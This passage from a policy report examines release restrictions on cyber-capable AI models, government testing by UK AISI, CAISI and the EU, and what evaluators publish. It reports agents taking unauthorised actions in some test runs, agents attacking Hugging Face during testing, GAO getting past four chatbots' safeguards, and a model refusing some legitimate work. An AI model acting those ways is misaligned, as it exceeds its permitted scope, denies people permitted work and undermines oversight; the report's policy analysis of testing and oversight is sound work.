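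Delaying a model's release helps only if defenders use the time to install fixes. If organisations install fixes at a steady rate and take 90 days on average, about 14 per cent would have installed a given fix after a two-week delay, and about 81 per cent after five months. In American health care, where patching takes 491 days on average, only about 26 per cent would have installed it after five months. A short delay therefore mostly helps organisations that already patch quickly.

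A published fix can also help attackers for a while, because it shows where the flaw was. As models get better at exploiting known flaws, installing updates late becomes more dangerous, so a programme that produces thousands of fixes also has to help people install them.

For a model like Mythos Preview, the best-supported approach is to give early access to the people who maintain shared software, then release the model more widely with safeguards that have held up in testing. This gives defenders some advantage and lets the developer change its mind. The approach helps less if a comparable model without safeguards becomes available before the vulnerabilities are fixed.

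### Objections to restricting access

Restricting access favours large firms. The launch partners of Project Glasswing include several of the world's most valuable companies. Two of the partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security services, and early access to the best tool could help them win customers from smaller rivals. Small organisations may need the help most because they have the fewest staff to deal with an attack.

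Anthropic responds that the partners maintain software that everyone else depends on. Anthropic also included the Linux Foundation, paid for much of the use through credits, and later invited utilities and non-profit groups. OpenAI lets individuals apply for Daybreak Blue if they verify their identity and secure their accounts.

These measures reduce the unfairness but do not remove it. In June Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. At the time, about 200 organisations had access or an invitation, well under 1 per cent of that number. Free updates to shared software help smaller organisations, but they still have to search their own code and settings for vulnerabilities themselves.

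Another objection is that holding a model back achieves little if others catch up within months. Anthropic expected many companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. Some of Anthropic's lead disappeared sooner. GPT-5.5 caught up with the first version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones in May, and GLM-5.3 roughly matched it on ExploitBench in August.

A lead of a few months is still valuable if defenders use it well. By Anthropic's count, Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in less than two months. But the next model could still be used to exploit any flaw that has been found but not repaired. The objection is therefore strongest where repairs are slow, as they have been in volunteer-run open-source projects, and weaker for companies that own their code and can release a fix themselves.

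Critics can also point out that developers gain from alarming claims. Calling a model too dangerous to sell suggests that it is very capable, and organisations worried by the announcement are likely customers for the developer's defensive products. Forlini reports that OpenAI regards sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue. Anthropic's $100 million was in credits for its own model, so it brought in new users and probably cost the company less than that amount.

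Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model for a time, and OpenAI delayed Astra by several weeks, then sold customers a version that refused some legitimate work. These decisions went against the companies' commercial interests, which makes it less likely that the warnings were only advertising. They do not show that every claim was accurate, because a company that believes a danger is real can still benefit from describing it in the most impressive terms.

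It is better to judge each claim by whether people without a stake in the sale can confirm it. AISI and Irregular confirmed large improvements in attacking skill. The total number of serious flaws is much less certain, because it depends on unfinished reviews and disputed ratings, and few outsiders can yet assess OpenAI's browser and operating-system results.

### How far government tests affected the decisions

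Neither company cited a government test as a reason for its original decision. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview before AISI published anything about it. The June expansion followed several weeks of work with partners, maintainers and the US government, but Anthropic did not say what the government had asked for or advised.

OpenAI's announcement of Astra on 1 September relied on the company's own benchmarks and experts. The system card's section on cyber capability added one outside tester, Irregular, but no government body. However, VPN Central's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders* (2026) reports that CAISI and UK AISI were involved in evaluating an earlier OpenAI security model in April.

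Before the release, AISI also tested Astra's tendency to attack out-of-scope targets, but it published the results more than three weeks after the release. The public accounts do not show whether OpenAI knew the results when it set the release terms, or whether it changed anything because of them.

The gap was even shorter for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released four days after AISI finished testing it on Zero Energy. OpenAI may have received early findings and adjusted its filters, or it may have already settled the release terms.

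The government intervened most clearly through export controls. After Anthropic introduced Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to suspend all access to Mythos 5 and the public Fable 5. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations with the government's approval. In its summary of these events, Anthropic does not say whether a CAISI test contributed to the order or the decision to lift it.

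## Who can require a test and who sees the result

In the UK and the US, a developer decides whether the government may test a model before its release. In the EU, the European Commission has been able to demand access to general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and it can fine a developer that refuses.

Governments need a developer's consent to test a model only if the public cannot get it, as with an unreleased model or a version without safeguards. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 after its weights became public. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in spring 2026. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that GAO investigators got past the safeguards of all four and took less than 12 hours to obtain information from each that could be used in an attack.

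### British testing by agreement

UK AISI has sometimes received more access than a law would probably guarantee. OpenAI, for example, gave it unreleased safeguards, less restricted models and regular meetings with OpenAI's team. But developers do not share their training methods, and they decide when to release their models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks before AISI published its Zero Energy result.

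AISI chooses what to publish. Its reports usually include scores, the number of runs, token budgets and known faults in the test. They leave out attack routes and the details of dangerous tasks.

In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government said it would seek to regulate the developers of the most powerful models by law. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has proposed a private member's bill to create an AI authority. Neither has given AISI the right to demand a model for testing.

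Such a right would stop a developer from refusing a test or withdrawing after a bad result. It could also make companies more guarded, with lawyers providing only what the law requires instead of engineers answering questions as they did before. A law could avoid much of this problem by guaranteeing basic access and leaving any further access to agreement between the government and the developer.

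### CAISI's agreements with five companies

CAISI's predecessor announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. According to MeriTalk, CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*).

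The new agreements let CAISI test models before and after release, including in classified facilities, and bring in evaluators from other agencies. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that developers often supply models with reduced safeguards or none, and that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

Most of CAISI's evaluations are not public. NIST's list of CAISI's posts up to June shows only a few reports on named models, including two on DeepSeek models and two on American models that CAISI tested with UK AISI in 2024. The number of reports is only roughly comparable to the number of evaluations, because CAISI has not defined what it counts as one evaluation and a single report can cover several models.

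### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Some officials thought it told a new group to do work that CAISI was already doing, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which carries a Wall Street Journal story. The order's text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, only partly supports that reading. Section 3 has these main provisions:

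- The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified way to measure models' cyber capabilities.
- The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.
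- The government and the developers choose together which trusted partners get early access.
- Nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence or approval for a new model.

The agencies must consult NIST, CAISI's parent body, but the order does not mention CAISI or cancel its agreements. The order therefore created a second, voluntary route for cyber testing, led by security agencies. There was no existing compulsory review for it to transfer to them.

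The 30-day period ends when trusted partners receive the model, which may be long before the public does. It is also a maximum, so the framework could allow less time. Thirty days would be enough for UK AISI's light rounds of testing and the manual work that follows a surprising result, but not for the several further weeks that AISI allows when there is a large jump in capability, which is when testing matters most.

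The government has other ways to pressure a developer. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that in June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes the result as a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models. De Mooy thinks developers probably cooperate because resisting would be worse for them. A company that has seen a rival lose access to its market may not feel free to refuse a voluntary test.

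The agencies had 60 days to design the framework. They met the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose what the framework contained or who had seen it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models. He did not name the companies taking part, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

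The framework was still secret on 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports. That month the administration reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for records under the Freedom of Information Act. But the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

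### CAISI loses its public role

Soon after Trump signed the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while agencies put the order into effect. They also told it to take down its May announcement. This account comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal and also said that CAISI was still testing models internally.

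OpenAI argued for preserving CAISI's power. David Sacks, a White House adviser and venture capitalist, warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow the release of new models.

Despite the halt, CAISI reported on GLM-5.2 and NIST published the Kimi K3 assessment in July, and CAISI gave its view of GLM-5.3 in September. All three are Chinese open-weight models, so these publications do not show what CAISI found in unreleased American models.

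AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research by November. Two former officials told AP anonymously that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

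AP puts CAISI's budget of $10 million a year at about an eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies roughly $80 million for UK AISI. CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. In April, the White House forced out its director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the head of NIST has been doing the job since.

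In September Trump and leading AI companies agreed to a voluntary accord under which the companies will work with "independent auditors", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The administration has not said how it will monitor whether they do. A company that hires its own auditor can limit what the auditor sees and can choose a different one next time. It can also limit what a government tester sees if access is voluntary, but it can't choose a different government tester.

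### American bills that would require more

Several members of Congress want to put testing, or other controls on AI, into law.

| Proposal | Main effect | Progress by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Requires NSA review before release | Introduced on 10 November, in committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Sets rules on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports | A sponsor outlined changes on 19 November |
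| AI Kill Switch Act | Lets the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown | Introduced in July, in committee |
| Bill on CAISI's status | Puts CAISI into law and authorises its funding | House Science Committee advanced it on 25 June |

The American AI Security Act would change testing the most. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would then generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. Sixty days would allow the longer studies that the executive order's window excludes. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. That protects companies from endless delay, but an understaffed evaluator would let models through untested.

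The AI Kill Switch Act responds to the attack on Hugging Face but might not have covered it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill applies to systems that a company offers to others, and to incidents outside structured testing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested, and the model mainly responsible had not been released.

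Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes the bill on CAISI's status as an attempt to put the centre into law. This would make the centre harder for a president to abolish, but would not by itself oblige any company to hand over a model. In October Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

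Any of these bills that Congress does not pass before the new session starts in January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, though it is unclear what they will do about AI (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Trump will still be able to veto a bill.

### The European Commission's powers

Of the three governments, the EU has the strongest formal powers, which its AI Act gives to the Commission. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

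The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of computer arithmetic). Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

The Commission, acting through its AI Office, can evaluate a model to judge compliance if the developer's documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its panel of scientific experts. It can appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code. If an evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

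A developer that refuses access or ignores such a measure risks a fine of up to €15 million, or up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover if that turnover exceeds €500 million.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories must always assess four risks: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code defines cyber offence as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, whether by making them easier for unskilled people or by increasing the damage they do.

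For each of these risks, a signatory defines levels of capability, tests the model, decides whether the risk is acceptable and sends a report to the AI Office. The signatory must involve independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or it cannot find a qualified evaluator. The code does not set a score at which a model becomes too dangerous, so OpenAI can use its own Critical threshold and another company can set a different one, although the AI Office can challenge either.

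None of the cyber tests described so far came from these powers. The AI Office's part in the 2025 joint testing exercise was voluntary.

The powers also have limits. The Act covers models that a developer places on the EU market, so it may not cover a model that a company uses only internally, as under the AI Kill Switch Act. A recall would do little about an open-weight model that people have already copied. The Commission would also gain little from the right to demand a model without people who can build and run a difficult cyber test like Zero Energy.

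### What published reports include and leave out

Published government reports vary a great deal in how much a reader can check.

| Report | What readers get | What they do not get |
|---|---|---|
| AISI on Zero Energy | Runs, times, costs, network design and the router error | The routes the models used |
| AISI on the July incident | Counts of unauthorised actions, models and a timeline | Full transcripts, which AISI was sharing with METR |
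| CAISI and AISI on Kimi K3 | Benchmark scores and steps completed | Names of the American comparison models |
| CAISI on hijacking DeepSeek's models | Some attack success rates | The private test scenarios |
| GAO on four chatbots | Main findings and the companies' replies | Prompts, methods and which chatbot did what |
| The NSA-led framework | The order that created it | Criteria, tests and results |

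Most readers lose little by not seeing the routes through Zero Energy. They can still judge how strong the result is, because AISI disclosed the router error and said that there were no human defenders. Publishing the routes would help attackers more than it would help critics.

The Kimi K3 assessment has a more serious omission. It does not name the American models that were well ahead of Kimi K3, although the names would not have helped anyone attack a network. Without them, readers cannot tell how many months behind Kimi K3 was.

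GAO had a better reason to leave names out of its detailed findings. It agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to compare the chatbots, and readers who saw the names would probably have compared them anyway. GAO also published the companies' written replies, including OpenAI's request for clarity about where details of the attack plans came from.

### The case for and against secrecy

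Publishing too much about a test can help attackers, and it can spoil the test because models can look up published solutions and developers can train models on them. A leak could also waste the months of work that go into building a range like Zero Energy.

But secrecy also hides mistakes. If AISI had classified its report on Zero Energy and released only the score of 12 out of 12, outsiders would not have known about the router error and would have thought the result stronger than it was. Agencies with access to a classified report could still find such errors, but fewer people would be looking, and they might have less reason to look.

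Classification also means that the American government could widen or narrow its reviews under the executive order without telling the public or consulting anyone, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that the director of the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. Its paper *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the work. These centres have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. But they depend on the government, including the agencies they would be checking, so they would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure. The paper also proposes that NIST publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners,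 since there is little reason to keep these criteria secret.

De Mooy suggests borrowing from export controls. For decades, the US has published the technical thresholds at which its export rules apply, such as the length of an encryption key, so developers know whether the rules cover them. It has kept its methods of assessment classified.

A published threshold works less well for hacking ability than for encryption. Anyone can measure an encryption key's length, but a model's score depends on the tasks, the scaffold and the token budget. Training compute is easier to state, and the EU already uses it as a first screen. But it is only a rough guide, since AISI found that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview performed much better under the same name. Governments could publish a compute threshold to decide which models they test, describe in words the capability that concerns them, and keep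 the scored tasks secret.

### A graded scheme for publication

The existing reports suggest that evaluators should decide separately about each kind of material, instead of classifying or releasing a whole report. One possible scheme is:

| Material | Who should get it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Headline result | Everyone | Within 30 days of the model's release |
| General method and known faults | Everyone | With the headline result |
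| Full method, including scaffold and test design | Other government evaluators and vetted reviewers | On request, and everyone once the test is retired |
| Secret tasks and their solutions | The evaluator and one outside checker | While the test is in use |
| Transcripts | The developer and vetted reviewers | After the evaluator removes passwords and personal data |

The headline result should include the model version, the number of runs, the success rate with its margin of error, the token budget and which safeguards were on. AISI already publishes most of this. It published its results on GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks and on GPT-6.2 Astra's performance on Zero Energy within 30 days of each model's release, so a 30-day deadline is realistic. If a developer never releases a model, the evaluator could share the result confidentially with a legislative committee.

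Other evaluators need the full method because small choices, such as the temperature setting, can change a score. If two institutes got different results for the same model, they could compare settings before concluding that one of them was wrong. Secret tasks should go to only one outside checker, because wider sharing makes a leak more likely. The checker could confirm that each task is solvable and measures what the evaluator claims.

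Transcripts are the hardest material to share because they may contain working attacks, but scores alone can hide serious problems. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, told AP that an agent can reach the right answer after making a huge mistake, which only a record of its steps would reveal.

Reviewers would not have to read every transcript. AISI's agents took unauthorised actions in ten of the 122 runs in July, so a reviewer who picked 20 of the 122 transcripts at random would have had about an 85 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten. Recognising the unauthorised actions would be harder. A long run can produce millions of tokens, so reviewers would need software to search for suspicious actions and would have to check what it found.

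If a transcript reveals an unrepaired software flaw, the people who maintain the software should be told first, under the usual rules of coordinated disclosure. The rest of the transcript can be shared before the repair if the evaluator can remove the flaw's details.

An agency should be able to withhold more than the scheme normally allows, but it should publicly state the kind of material withheld, give a general reason and set a date to reconsider. Someone outside the agency should approve the decision. Outside approval is particularly important for the NSA, because it also breaks into foreign networks and may have its own uses for what a test reveals.

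UK AISI could adopt the scheme without a new law if developers accept it in their access agreements. Congress could write it into the bill on CAISI's status, which would make it harder for officials to block publication just by issuing an instruction. Preparing transcripts and briefing reviewers would take staff, and CAISI would struggle to do much of it on $10 million a year.
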